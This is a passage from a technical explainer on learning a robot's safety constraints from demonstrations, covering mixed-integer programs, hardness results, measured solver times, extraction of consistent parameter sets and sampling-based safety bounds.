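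The U-shaped obstacle takes three boxes in the plane, so each demonstrated state needs 12 variables and each open state on an unsafe trajectory needs 3. If each of the six demonstrations and 125 unsafe trajectories had ten states, the program would have about 3,700 variables, roughly 1/200 as many as for the arm. The U still took longer to solve, at 27.3 seconds compared with 1.2 seconds for the arm.

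The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to the running time, which depends more on how early the solver can rule out large groups of choices.

### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers usually work by branch and bound. The solver first lets every 0-or-1 variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program, called the relaxation, that it can solve quickly. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the original problem. If the relaxation's solution gives some of these variables fractional values, the solver picks one of them and makes two copies of the problem, one with that variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1. It repeats the process on each copy and drops any copy whose relaxation has no solution.

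To produce a certificate, the solver must drop every copy. Sixty undecided variables can lead to as many as 2^60 copies, about a billion billion, so the method depends on dropping most of them early.

The constant M makes this difficult. In an earlier example, (4, 5) is unsafe, (6, 6) is safe, and the query is whether (8, 7) could be unsafe. A box containing (4, 5) and (8, 7) also contains (6, 6), so the answer is no. Suppose coordinates run from 0 to 10 and M is 10. The safe state would have to move at least 2 to get past the left or right face of the box, and at least 1 to get past the top or bottom face. If that distance is s, the face's constraint holds whenever its variable is below 1 − s/M. The four variables can therefore be almost 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which add up to almost 3.4. The program only requires a sum of at least 1, so the relaxation accepts a box with a demonstrated state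 inside it.

This always happens if M is larger than the search range in every direction. The shortfalls for two opposite faces add up to the width of the box, which is less than M, so the variables for those two faces alone can add up to more than 1. In n dimensions the sum of all the variables can exceed n, and the relaxation always allows a demonstrated state to lie in the box.

The same problem arises for unsafe trajectories. If a trajectory has four open states and M is 7, the solver can set each state's variable to 1/4. The box may then miss all four states by up to 5.25, although the arm's search range for positions is only 3 wide.

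Solvers can fix some of this before they branch. In the example, the box must reach from 4 to 8 in one dimension and from 5 to 7 in the other, so the state (6, 6) can't be outside any of the four faces, and the solver finds the contradiction immediately. Using a separate, smaller M for each condition also helps. But both methods need some information about where the box is, and a long unsafe trajectory gives little, since any of its open states might be the one inside.

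The solver also repeats work when there are several boxes, because the boxes are interchangeable. Every arrangement of three boxes appears in the program 3! = 6 times under different numberings, and every arrangement of ten boxes appears 10! = 3,628,800 times. These copies do little harm when the solver only has to find one arrangement that fits, but to prove that none fits, it may have to rule out each arrangement under every numbering.

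One fix is to number the boxes in order of their left edges. Any union of boxes can be numbered this way, so this doesn't reduce coverage or weaken the certificates. Another is to assign a state known to be unsafe to box 1. But if both fixes are used and the box that contains the state isn't the leftmost, they exclude the true constraint, and the certificates may be wrong.

### Which problems are hard in principle

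A better solver could avoid some but not all of this work. In the table, "labeled states" means the learner knows which individual states are unsafe, and "polynomial" means the running time grows as a fixed power of the amount of data.

| Problem | Dimension grows | Number of pieces grows, in the plane | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One halfspace, labeled states | polynomial | does not apply | polynomial |
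| Several faces of unknown direction, labeled states | NP-complete with two faces | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Several unsafe boxes, labeled states | NP-complete with two boxes | NP-complete | polynomial |
| One unsafe box, unsafe trajectories | NP-complete | does not apply | polynomial |
| One safe box, unsafe trajectories | polynomial | does not apply | polynomial |

The results on faces of unknown direction come from Megiddo's *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability* (1988). One version of the problem is to find two hyperplanes such that all points of one set lie on the inner side of both, while every point of the other set lies beyond at least one. For a robot, the region inside both hyperplanes is a safe set with two faces that may tilt in any direction.

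Megiddo's proof encodes a logic puzzle as a set of points. Each yes-or-no variable gets its own axis, and a few points along that axis force the first hyperplane's coefficient to be either between 6 and 7, for yes, or between −7 and −6, for no. The second hyperplane's coefficient encodes the opposite answer. One more point for each clause excludes the answers that violate it, so two suitable hyperplanes exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

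If the dimension n and the number of hyperplanes are both fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A hyperplane can split m points in only about m^n ways, up to a constant factor, so an algorithm can try every combination of splits. This is still slow, because for 1,000 points m^n is a million in the plane and 10^18 in six dimensions.

Giannopoulos, Knauer and Rote (2009), in *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension*, show that the growing exponent is probably unavoidable. They prove that for two hyperplanes the exponent must rise in proportion to the dimension, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long logic puzzles take to solve. They prove the same for finding the largest group of linear inequalities that can all hold together. Chou and colleagues face a similar problem with imperfect demonstrations,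 when the program ignores as few unsafe trajectories as it can. Faster algorithms exist when the dimension and the number of discarded inequalities are both small, so it helps if few labels are wrong.

Allowing more faces than necessary doesn't make the problem much easier either. If a polytope has to separate some points from p others, it can easily do so with one face for each of the p points. According to *Learning convex polyhedra with margin* (2018), it is NP-hard to get within a factor of nearly p of the smallest number of faces.

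Boxes avoid tilted faces, but finding the fewest boxes needed is hard even in the plane. *Approximability of (Simultaneous) Class Cover for Boxes* (Cardinal, Dallant and Iacono, 2021) studies how to cover all red points and no blue ones with the fewest boxes. If the red points are unsafe states and the blue points are demonstrated states, the fewest boxes needed is the number N₀ at which the method of adding boxes stops. Bereg and colleagues had already proved the problem NP-hard, and Cardinal and colleagues show that even getting within a factor of 1 + 1/260 of the smallest number is NP-hard.

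Their proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which is to choose the fewest nodes in a network so that every link touches a chosen node. Each node becomes a vertical lane in the plane. Each link becomes three red points, one in each of its two nodes' lanes and one between them, with blue points that limit which boxes fit. Each link needs its own box for the middle point, and that box can cover at most one of the other two. A tall box along a node's lane covers the remaining point, and the same box can do this for every link of that node. The minimum number of boxes is therefore the number of links plus the minimum number of chosen nodes.

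Bereg and colleagues also gave a fast algorithm that finds a solution whose number of boxes exceeds the minimum, N₀, by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of N₀. This approximation is too loose for certifying safe space, because allowing just one box more than N₀ shrinks the guaranteed-safe set to the demonstrated states.

In high dimensions, the problem is NP-complete even with two boxes. The proof is short but isn't in the papers above. It is known to be NP-complete to decide whether people can be split into two teams so that no trio on a given list ends up entirely on one team. Give each person a dimension and an unsafe state one unit along it. For each trio, let a demonstration visit the state one unit along all three members' dimensions. A box that contains a trio's three unsafe states also contains that demonstrated state, so two boxes fit the data exactly when such a split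 exists.

Obstacles are much easier to learn when they are far enough apart. *Learning Weakly Convex Sets in Metric Spaces* (2021) merges any two boxes at most a distance θ apart into the smallest box around both. A robot that knows its obstacles are boxes more than θ apart can start with a tiny box at each unsafe state and keep merging. Two unsafe states at most θ apart must belong to the same obstacle, so every merged box lies inside a true one and is guaranteed unsafe. If a merged box contains a demonstrated state, no set of boxes more than θ apart fits the data. The whole procedure takes polynomial time in any dimension, but the robot has to know θ and the individual unsafe states.

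Even a single unsafe box is hard to learn from unsafe trajectories, because each one shows only that at least one of its points is unsafe. Auer (1998), in *On Learning from Ambiguous Information*, reports a result from earlier work with Long and Srinivasan on groups of points in which at least one is positive. If an algorithm could learn a box from arbitrary groups in time polynomial in the dimension and the group size, then RP would equal NP. Randomized algorithms could then efficiently solve all NP-complete problems, which few researchers believe. Auer's own algorithm is efficient but, like the earlier positive results, requires independent points.

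Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012), in *On multiple-instance learning of halfspaces*, prove the same kind of result for the consistency test itself. Deciding whether a halfspace fits such groups is NP-complete if the groups have three or more points. Their proof turns each clause of a logic puzzle into a group of three points, and it adapts easily to an unsafe box:

1. Give each variable of the puzzle two axes, one for "true" and one for "false". The state one unit along an axis stands for that value.
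2. Turn a clause such as "x or not y or z" into an unsafe trajectory whose three open states stand for x true, y false and z true.
3. For each variable, let a demonstration visit the state one unit along both of its axes.

A box that contains both the "true" and the "false" state of a variable also contains that variable's demonstrated state, so a consistent box can contain at most one of each variable's "true" and "false" states. It must also satisfy at least one part of every clause. Such a box exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

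This construction needs two dimensions for every variable. In a fixed dimension the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because only the position of the box's limits relative to the states in the data matters. With m states in n dimensions, there are at most about m^(2n) boxes to try. For 1,000 states, that is 10^12 boxes in the plane and 10^36 in six dimensions, so the polynomial bound is of little practical use for a six-dimensional obstacle.

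These are all worst-case results. Trajectories sampled around a robot's demonstrations probably do not resemble an encoded logic puzzle, and a solver may handle them easily.

### Measured running times

The 2021 version of Chou and colleagues' longer article lists approximate times for all its experiments, which ran in MATLAB on a 2017 four-core laptop.

| Experiment | n | Unsafe trajectories used | Sampling | Constraint recovery |
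|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, grid | 2 | 300,000 | 11.5 min | 3 min |
| Two obstacles, grid | 2 | 150,000 | 4.5 min | 4.5 min |
| Car, grid | 2 | 10,000 | 2 h | 4 min |
| Car with human driver, grid | 2 | 10,000 | 1 h | 2 min |
| Slope limit, grid | 1 | 10,000 | 30 min | 4 min |
| U, three boxes | 2 | 125 | 1.5 min | 27.3 s |
| Arm, computed motions | 6 | 15,000 | 12.5 min | 1.2 s |
| Arm, human motions | 6 | 1,500 | 9 min | 1.2 s |
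| Quadrotor | 3 | 500 | 8.5 min | 11.9 s |

Sampling took longer than solving in every experiment except the one with two obstacles. For the computed arm motions, it took more than 600 times as long. Sampling was slowest for the car because its limited steering leaves few lower-cost trajectories to find.

The arm's short solve times are weak evidence that the programs stay fast in high dimensions, because its unknown set was a safe box. The smallest box around the demonstrated states then fits any consistent data, so the solver has almost nothing to search for. The quadrotor's unknown set was also a safe box, but its program took ten times as long as the computed arm's with about a tenth of the variables. No experiment in the table has an unsafe box in more than two dimensions, and only one has more than one box.

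The grid times probably don't measure search either. The slope problem took four minutes with only about 30 cells, so most of that time likely went into processing the trajectories.

The table also doesn't separate the first fit from the later tests, although a test that has to rule out every θ is usually slower. Measuring how solving time grows would require varying the dimension, the number of boxes and the amount of data one at a time, and timing the tests that end in a certificate. A current computer and solver would shorten all the times but wouldn't show how they grow.

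### Making the programs smaller

Many unsafe trajectories are redundant. For every family of constraints, if trajectory A's open states include all of trajectory B's, any constraint that explains B also explains A, so the learner can drop A without losing coverage.

A safe box allows much more pruning. Let B again be the smallest box around the demonstrated states. For each side of B, among the trajectories that leave B only on that side, only the one with the smallest overshoot matters. A six-dimensional box has 12 sides, so at most 12 such trajectories matter, however many the robot has sampled. A trajectory that leaves B on several sides matters only if no other trajectory fits inside the smallest box around B and that trajectory.

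For a single unsafe box, one known unsafe state removes at least half of the face variables. If a demonstrated state is to the right of the unsafe state, it can't also be to the left of a box that contains the unsafe state. The same holds in every dimension, so at most one of each pair of opposite faces remains possible.

The learner can also add conditions only as it needs them. It starts with all the demonstrations and a few unsafe trajectories, and solves for a θ that fits them. If there is none, no θ fits the full program either, and the learner has its certificate without using the rest of the data. Otherwise it checks the θ against the remaining trajectories. If the θ fits all of them, it fits the full data. If not, the learner adds some of the trajectories it doesn't fit and solves again. Either way the final answer is exact, and each check takes little compute, about a million comparisons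 for the arm.

Another option is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which Chou and colleagues suggest. It doesn't need M, so there is no risk of choosing M too small. It handles logical statements such as "this state is beyond the left face or beyond the right face" together with linear inequalities. When some choices conflict, it can store the conflict as a new rule and never try that combination again. For curved convex shapes, Chou and colleagues suggest a related method that combines logic with convex optimization. They don't report how either method compares in speed with mixed-integer programming, and changing the solver doesn't remove the worst-case limits.

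The biggest reduction comes from replacing the sampled trajectories with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) optimality conditions, as Chou and colleagues did in their 2020 work on locally optimal demonstrations. Roughly, if changing a demonstration slightly would lower its cost, some constraint must prevent the change, and a face of a box can do so only if the demonstration touches it. The program needs four 0-or-1 variables for each combination of demonstrated state, box and face. With one six-dimensional unsafe box and 42 demonstrated states, that makes 2,016 variables instead of 60,504.

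One test used an arm that served drinks at a bar. The 15 unknown numbers described the bar top, a cabinet, the space around the customer and the allowed tilt of the drink. The whole arm had to avoid the obstacles, so the program checked 18 points on it instead of one. This would multiply the number of variables in the older program by 18, so the older method could use only a few trajectories and did not identify the bar top and the cabinet as unsafe. The KKT program recovered the safe and unsafe sets exactly from five human demonstrations. One fit took 17.2 seconds for the arm and 19.4 seconds for the quadrotor with the payload.

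Tests at single points were also slow, averaging 16.4 seconds for the arm and 26.6 for the quadrotor. At 16.4 seconds each, the roughly 150 tests needed to find the corners of a six-dimensional box would take 41 minutes, and testing every cell of a million-cell grid would take about 190 days.

The test can be much faster for simple shapes. When the arm had to avoid glassware inside an elliptical cylinder, a test took 0.073 seconds. Chou and colleagues used the test in a motion planner in place of the usual collision check, and the two new motions took 2 and 6 minutes to plan. They suggest starting each test from the results of earlier ones, since planners tend to check points that are close together.

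Chou and colleagues prove that the smaller program, which uses the KKT conditions, can never certify more unsafe states than the complete set of lower-cost trajectories would. In practice, it often certifies more than sampling does, because sampling finds only a fraction of those trajectories. But the KKT program needs the equations of the robot's motion, whereas sampling needs only a simulator. If the directions of the faces are unknown, the KKT conditions also contain products of unknowns. Chou and colleagues then loosen the conditions, which keeps the certificates correct, but the program no longer returns a usable θ.

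## Computing the full set of consistent parameters

A consistency test that leaves a point undecided doesn't show whether nearly all consistent constraints mark the point safe or nearly none do. To tell these cases apart, the learner needs a probability distribution over F, the set of consistent constraints. A uniform distribution over F depends on the set's extent and volume, so the learner has to describe F explicitly.

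Chou and colleagues computed the full set of consistent parameters in their 2020 work on planning with uncertain constraints. They count a parameter vector θ as consistent if it makes every demonstration locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the demonstration that respects the constraints would lower its cost.

Suppose an obstacle in the plane is a box with its lower left corner at (0, 0). The learner knows that corner but not the right edge r or the top edge t, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 10. A demonstration visits (4, 5), so r is below 4, t is below 5, or both. (This example uses only the safety of that state and ignores costs.) Plotted as points (r, t), the possible obstacles form an L, made of a strip 10 wide and 5 high with a piece 4 wide and 5 high on top of its left end. The area of the L is 70.

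If every obstacle in F is equally likely, the point (1, 1) is unsafe with probability 51/70, or 73%, and (9, 1) is unsafe with probability 4/70, or 6%. Under a consistency test, both points would be undecided.

### Finding and removing the largest box

The algorithm looks for the largest box in parameter space in which every parameter vector fits the demonstrations. Each point in this space represents a whole obstacle. A box with center θ and half-widths s contains the vectors whose i-th entry is θᵢ + sᵢuᵢ, where each uᵢ is between −1 and 1.

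There are infinitely many such vectors, but robust optimization replaces them with their worst case. If the fit requires a·θ ≤ b for some known a and b, the condition holds throughout the box exactly when

a·θ + Σ |aᵢ| sᵢ ≤ b.

For example, the condition t ≤ 5 holds throughout a box centered at t = 2 if the box's half-width along t is at most 3.

The optimality conditions also contain multipliers, which measure how strongly each constraint restricts a demonstration. In general, different values of θ could need different multipliers, but when the unknowns are the limits of boxes, one set of multipliers works for every consistent θ. A multiplier can be nonzero only if a face of a box touches a demonstrated state, and that contact fixes the limit's value, so any limit that can still vary has a multiplier of zero.

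The volume of a box is proportional to the product of its half-widths, which is awkward for a solver to maximize. Chou and colleagues maximize the geometric mean of the half-widths, (s₁s₂…s_d)^(1/d), where d is the number of parameters. The same box maximizes both, and the geometric mean fits into a mixed-integer second-order cone program, which standard solvers handle. Maximizing the sum of the side lengths would be easier still, but it would favor long, thin boxes. A 10 by 0.1 box has a larger sum than a 5 by 5 square but only 1/25 of its area.

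The algorithm finds the largest box, excludes it from the search, and repeats until no θ is left. In the example, it removes the 10 by 5 strip, then the 4 by 5 piece, and stops.

When a demonstration fixes a limit exactly, F has zero width in that direction. Every box then has volume zero, so the objective is the same for a large box as for a single point. The learner has to leave such limits out of the product.

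### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem is that if the algorithm stops, its output covers F. This holds for any parameterization, because the algorithm stops only when no remaining θ satisfies the optimality conditions.

In practice, when a solver excludes a box, it must either leave the box's edge in the search or also exclude a small margin around the box. If the edge stays in, the search can keep returning boxes with no volume. Excluding a margin avoids this, but the output can then miss slivers of F thinner than the margin.

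According to the second theorem, the algorithm stops in finite time if the unknown set is a union of boxes. Chou and colleagues first show that F is then a finite union of boxes too. Once the solver has set all the 0-or-1 variables, each limit is confined to its own interval, regardless of the other limits. Extending every face of these boxes across the whole parameter space cuts it into a finite grid. Each box that the algorithm extracts consists of whole grid cells, so each round removes at least one cell. (The argument relies on the boxes having positive volume, which is another reason to leave exactly known limits out of the product.)

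This proof gives a very weak bound on the running time. If F consists of 10 boxes in 30 dimensions, the grid can have 19^30 cells, or about 2 × 10^38.

### Why finite can be very long

Suppose there are five obstacles like the one in the example, each with its own demonstrated state, and the match between states and obstacles is known. F then has ten dimensions, and each of its members combines one point from each of five L shapes. The largest box takes the 10 by 5 strip from every L. It covers (5/7)^5, or about 19%, of F's volume, and covering the rest takes more than a few boxes.

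Within a single L, no box contains both (9, 1) and (1, 9), because it would also contain (9, 9), which isn't in F. Picking one of these two points for each obstacle gives 2^5 = 32 members of F, and no box inside F contains two of them. Any method that covers F with boxes therefore needs at least 32 boxes, or at least 1,024 with ten obstacles.

More data can increase the number of boxes needed. If demonstrations pass through (3, 8), (5, 5) and (8, 3) around each obstacle, F is smaller, but each L becomes a staircase that takes four boxes to cover. Five obstacles then need at least 4^5 = 1,024 boxes.

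The programs also get harder as the list grows. Each new box has to lie beyond one of the 2d sides of every box already removed, so each removed box adds 2d binary variables. In the ten-dimensional example with 1,024 boxes, the last program has about 20,000 more binary variables than the first.

Chou and colleagues suggest dividing the parameter space among several processors and running the algorithm on each part. This shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the number of boxes, and it may split some of them. When the evidence about each obstacle is separate, a learner could do better by extracting a separate list of boxes for each obstacle. In the last example, that would take 5 × 4 = 20 boxes instead of 1,024. This doesn't work when one piece of evidence could be due to several obstacles, because their parameters are then linked.

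### Zonotopes for other shapes

For many other parameterizations, F has slanted or curved sides, and no finite number of boxes can cover it exactly. If F is a right triangle with its legs along the axes, the largest box covers half of it and leaves two smaller triangles of the same shape. Filling the remaining triangles the same way covers 99.2% of the original after 127 boxes. In six dimensions, the first box covers only 1.5% of the corresponding shape.

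For such cases, Chou and colleagues use zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points that one can reach from a center by moving some distance along each of several line segments, in either direction. Two segments in the plane give a parallelogram, and a box is the special case with one segment along each axis. The worst-case condition is almost the same as before:

a·θ + Σ |a·ℓᵢ| ≤ b,

where ℓᵢ is the i-th segment.

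Maximizing the volume of a zonotope would lead to a kind of program that has no reliable solvers. Chou and colleagues instead maximize the total length of the segments and require them to be nearly perpendicular, since parallel segments would give a long zonotope with no volume. A single set of multipliers is also no longer enough, so they let each multiplier vary linearly across the zonotope. Both changes introduce products of unknowns, which make the program harder to solve than the one for boxes.

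The finite-time theorem doesn't cover this version. Every zonotope is symmetric about its center, and finitely many symmetric pieces can't fill even a triangle without overlapping. The algorithm would therefore need a cutoff and would leave out a small part of F.

One test of the method used a curved obstacle in the plane with four unknown coefficients in its formula. Extracting F from one demonstration took 30 minutes. Because the coefficients affect the whole plane, a simulated collision on the right side also resolved the uncertainty on the left.

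### What has 30 dimensions

The abstract of the 2020 paper mentions constraints of up to 30 dimensions, where the dimensions are those of the parameter vector θ, not the constraint space. In the 30-dimensional experiment, a quadrotor flies through a maze with five unknown box-shaped obstacles. Each box has six limits, so θ has 5 × 6 = 30 entries. The constraint space is the quadrotor's position, so n is 3.

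| Experiment | Constraint space | Parameters | Demonstrations | Time to extract F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a payload | position (3), control effort (1) | 7 | 1 | 3.3 s |
| Arm beside a shelf | position (3) | 6 | 2 | 20 min |
| Quadrotor maze | position (3) | 30 | 5 | 1 s |
| Curved obstacle, zonotopes | position (2) | 4 | 1 | 30 min |

The largest θ took the least time, so the number of parameters doesn't predict computation time. Chou and colleagues attribute slow extraction mainly to the integer variables.

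The learner was also given the other obstacles, the cost function, the equations of motion, and the fact that the unknown obstacles were five axis-aligned boxes. The demonstrations revealed that the five obstacles were there but gave little information about their size. Under exact optimality conditions, a demonstration reveals an obstacle only by touching it, so the demonstrations determined at least five of the 30 numbers exactly, leaving at most 25 uncertain.

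Chou and colleagues don't report how many boxes they extracted. One second is only enough to solve a few programs of this kind, so F was probably a handful of large boxes. The learner probably also had a fixed numbering for the obstacles, since otherwise F would contain every arrangement 5! = 120 times. The result shows that extraction can be fast with 30 parameters when F has a simple shape, but it gives little information about a 30-dimensional constraint space or an F with many pieces.

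Finding even one consistent θ can be too slow when the obstacle needs many boxes. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, used the older box-fitting program as a baseline. They stopped it after one hour with 20 boxes for a car on hilly ground, after two hours with 6 boxes for a quadrotor near a tree, and after six hours with 10 boxes for a planar arm. In all three cases the boxes fitted poorly. With the tree, the baseline wrongly marked 14.9% of states as safe, compared with 0.6% for the average prediction of their Gaussian process. The true shapes were not unions of boxes, which put the baseline at a disadvantage, but a learner that can't find one member of F in that time can't list them all either.

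When demonstrations are imperfect, there may be no θ that satisfies the optimality conditions exactly. Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose the θ that comes closest, which gives a single answer. Chou and colleagues also relax the conditions into penalties, but computing the whole set then requires choosing how large a violation to accept, and F grows as that limit increases.

### Compared with testing points one at a time

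Once the learner has F as a list of boxes, it can classify points without a solver. Within one box of parameters, the limits vary independently, so each obstacle has a largest and a smallest version. A point is guaranteed safe if, for every box on the list, it lies outside the largest version of every obstacle. It is guaranteed unsafe if, for every box, it lies inside the smallest version of at least one obstacle. In the maze, the two checks take at most 60 comparisons in total per box.

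Extraction took 20 minutes for the arm beside the shelf. At 16.4 seconds per test, the speed in the earlier arm experiment by Chou and colleagues, only 73 point tests would fit in that time, and a motion planner can easily need thousands. This comparison is rough because the two tasks differ. At the speed of the much faster glassware tests, more than 16,000 would fit. Point tests are the better choice when each one is fast, when the robot needs only a few, or when F would break into too many pieces.

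If a point test doesn't finish, that point stays undecided, but all other answers still hold. An unfinished extraction gives only part of F, so it can falsely certify a point that is safe under every θ found so far but unsafe under a missing one. Leaving out data, by contrast, doesn't cause false certificates.

A partial list can still identify undecided points, as stored parameters from earlier tests can, so the solver needs to check only the points on which all the listed parameters agree.

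Knowing all of F also lets the learner compute the probability that a motion is safe. Chou and colleagues give each θ in F its prior probability, rescaled so that the total is 1. With a uniform prior, the probability that a motion is safe is the share of F's volume under which it is safe. Their planner searches for boxes inside F together with a motion that is safe for every θ in those boxes, so the boxes' share of F's volume is a lower bound on that probability. More complicated constraints require samples from F instead.

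For the quadrotor with the payload, the planner calculated that its first motion had a 69.10% chance of being safe. The motion was safe in 69.05% of 500,000 simulated trials. The close match confirms the calculation but not the prior, because the simulated constraints were drawn from the same uniform distribution over F. Demonstrations can't show which members of F are more likely, since every θ in F explains them equally well under this model. When Chou and colleagues used a prior that gives larger obstacles more weight, the planned paths were more cautious.

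In the maze, this kind of planning had an average cost of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that entered only guaranteed-safe space. The simulated obstacles again came from the distribution the planner assumed.

The robot can also update F while it moves, without going back to the demonstrations, because the stored boxes already account for them. Adding a laser scan of 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds in the maze, but adding one contact with only 300 points took 30 minutes in the arm task. The laser scan labels every point, whereas the contact labels only the group, so the solver has to consider many combinations. Parallel processing or faster integer solvers might shorten this. Using fewer contact points would too, but the result would be somewhat less accurate.

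## Sampling consistent constraints

A learner can plan with m randomly drawn members of F instead of listing all of F. Chou and colleagues did this for the arm beside the shelf, using 100 samples. Sampling is easy once the learner has F as a list of boxes. The boxes don't overlap, so it picks one with probability proportional to its volume and draws each parameter uniformly within it. If extracting the boxes takes too long to finish, the sampler has to explore F without them.

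### What a unanimous sample proves

A point is guaranteed safe if it is safe under every member of F. The points that are safe under all m sampled members include the whole guaranteed-safe set and usually some undecided points, because the sample can leave out the members under which those points are unsafe. The same happens with the guaranteed-unsafe set.

In the example where a cup spills at an unknown tilt between 2 and 5 degrees, the lowest of nine uniform draws is 2.3 degrees on average. With that lowest draw, a learner that relied on the nine samples would accept a tilt of 2.2 degrees, although the cup might spill at 2.1. Disagreement between samples still proves that a point is undecided.

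For a point chosen in advance, a simple bound limits what the samples can miss. Let p be the probability that the point is unsafe under a random draw from F.

1. One draw marks the point safe with probability 1 − p.
2. All m independent draws mark it safe with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm).
3. If p is larger than ln(1/δ)/m, this probability is below δ.

If all m draws mark the point safe, then with confidence 1 − δ, the probability p that a draw marks it unsafe is at most ln(1/δ)/m. For m = 300 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 3.0/300, or 1%.

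The bound doesn't depend on the dimension, and it also holds for a whole path chosen before seeing the samples. But reducing p to 0.1% takes 3,000 samples, and no number of samples reduces it to zero, whereas a consistency test can. In the cup example, a tilt of 2.02 degrees is unsafe under 0.67% of F, and there is a 13% chance that 300 samples all miss that part of F.

The probability p is also only as accurate as the prior over F. If people in a house tend to overfill their cups, low spill angles are more common there than under a uniform prior.

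### When the planner has seen the samples

The bound fails for points that a planner picks because the samples mark them safe. Suppose a building has 1,000 doors, and each is blocked in 2% of the consistent constraints, independently of the others. A particular door has a 0.23% chance of being open in all 300 samples, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 1,000 doors is open in all of them. A planner looking for an open door will find one of these and conclude that its risk is at most 1%, when it is 2%.

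The error can be much larger when the planner has more freedom. Suppose the safe set is a box in six dimensions, and each of its twelve limits is uniformly distributed over its own interval. The planner draws 300 safe boxes and uses their intersection. Each side of this region is the tightest of 300 sampled limits, and the true limit is even tighter with probability 1/301. The region therefore contains unsafe points with probability 1 − (300/301)^12, or 3.9%. In thirty dimensions, with sixty limits, the probability is 18%.

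The simplest solution is to draw new samples after choosing the path. The path then doesn't depend on those samples, so the original bound applies. If the path fails and the planner tries again, it needs another new batch, and the confidence has to cover all the attempts. For up to 20 attempts, each batch needs about 600 samples instead of 300 to keep the risk at 1%.

With N options, the chance that the samples mislead the learner about at least one of them is at most N times the chance for a single option, which gives a uniform bound of ln(N/δ)/m on p for every option. On a grid with ten cells per axis, each extra dimension requires only about 230 more samples to keep the bound for each cell at 1%. But a path through 20 cells could have 20 times the risk of a single cell, so keeping the risk of the whole path at 1% on a million-cell grid takes about 34,000 samples.

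Scenario optimization, a method from control engineering, bounds the risk of a plan that is safe under all the sampled constraints. If the planning problem is convex and the plan consists of d numbers, at most d of the samples determine the plan. The probability that its risk exceeds ε is then at most

Σ C(m, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(m−i), for i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m samples. The average risk is at most d/(m + 1). For the region with twelve limits, this gives 12/301, or 4.0%, which is close to the exact 3.9%.

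Planning around an obstacle isn't convex, because the average of a path that passes it on the left and one that passes it on the right can run through it. A weaker bound still holds if the planner would return the same plan after seeing only some s of the m samples, with s fixed in advance. For any fixed choice of s samples, the other m − s are independent tests of the resulting plan. If that plan's risk exceeds ε, it passes all of these tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−s). There are C(m, s) ways to choose the s samples, so the probability that the planner returns a plan with risk above ε is at most C(m, s)(1 − ε)^(m−s).

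The table lists how many samples each bound needs to limit the risk to 1% with 95% confidence.

| What the planner chooses | Samples |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the point or path is fixed in advance | 300 |
| One of 1,000 doors | 990 |
| One cell of a million-cell grid | 1,700 |
| A convex plan with 12 numbers | 1,800 |
| A convex plan with 60 numbers, such as 20 positions in space | 7,300 |
| Any plan that depends on at most 12 samples | 9,200 |

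Chou and colleagues compared their planner, which uses all of F, with a version of the scenario approach. Their quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size, and no flight within the time limit could satisfy every consistent constraint. The scenario planner kept sampling constraints and searching for a path that satisfied all of them. When no such path existed, it used the last path it had found.

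Over constraints drawn from F, the scenario planner averaged 1.30 violations of the true constraint per task, the planner that used all of F averaged 0.54, and a third planner that avoided only the guaranteed-unsafe states averaged 9.10. The planner with all of F did better than the scenario planner because it could choose which part of F to give up, while the scenario planner treated every sample as mandatory until it failed. None of the bounds above applies directly to the scenario planner, because the number of samples depended on the samples themselves.

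For constraints too complicated for their exact planner, Chou and colleagues used 100 sampled constraints. With a curved obstacle in two dimensions, their first path violated one of the 100. If the path had been fixed before sampling, this result would show with 95% confidence only that its risk of violation was below 4.7%. That bound doesn't apply here because the path was chosen using the samples. They acknowledge that planning with samples doesn't guarantee that a plan meets the required safety probability.

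### Hit-and-run inside F

When the learner has no list of boxes, it can start from one consistent θ found by a solver and move around F at random. Chou and colleagues suggested this in 2019, using the same hit-and-run method that they used to generate lower-cost trajectories:

1. Choose a random direction in parameter space.
2. Find the stretch of the line through θ in that direction that stays in F.
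3. Move to a random point on that stretch, and repeat.

Each step only checks whether given values of θ fit the data, which needs no solver. The samples approach a uniform distribution in the limit, but successive samples are close together and not independent, so the bounds above apply only if the sampler takes many steps between the samples it keeps.

If F is convex and about equally wide in every direction, the known bounds on the number of steps grow roughly with the cube of the number of parameters. That is manageable, but F is often much narrower in some directions than in others. Suppose F is a strip 10 long and 0.01 wide. In about 94% of directions, the segment of the line through θ that lies inside the strip is shorter than 0.1, so most steps barely move the sampler. Rescaling the axes helps. If the parameters are the limits of boxes, the sampler can also change one limit at a time,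 which lets it move freely along a thin strip parallel to an axis. It must hold constant any limit that the optimality conditions fix exactly.

The problem is worse when F has several pieces. Suppose the unsafe set is an interval on a line, demonstrations visit 2, 4.5 and 7, and an unsafe trajectory has two other states, at 4 and 5. The interval must contain 4 or 5, but not both, because 4.5 is safe. F therefore has two separate pieces of equal area. A sampler that starts in the piece where the interval contains 4, and follows only the stretch of line around its current θ, will never reach the other piece. All its samples will mark 5 as safe, although half of F marks it as unsafe.

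A sampler that considers every stretch of the line inside F can jump between pieces, but in high dimensions a random line from one piece is unlikely to hit another. A solver can help by finding a starting θ in each piece, as the consistency test at 5 does for the second piece. The learner would still need to know how large the pieces are to weight the samples from each piece correctly.

Missing a piece of F is harmless if it differs from a sampled piece only in how the boxes are numbered. If the safe set is a single box, F has only one piece, because every consistent safe box can shrink to the smallest box around the demonstrations and still fit the data.

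### Particle methods

Particle methods keep a set of sampled constraints, called particles. When a new demonstration arrives, the learner discards the particles that contradict it, copies the rest to restore the original number, and moves the copies a few random steps so that they differ.

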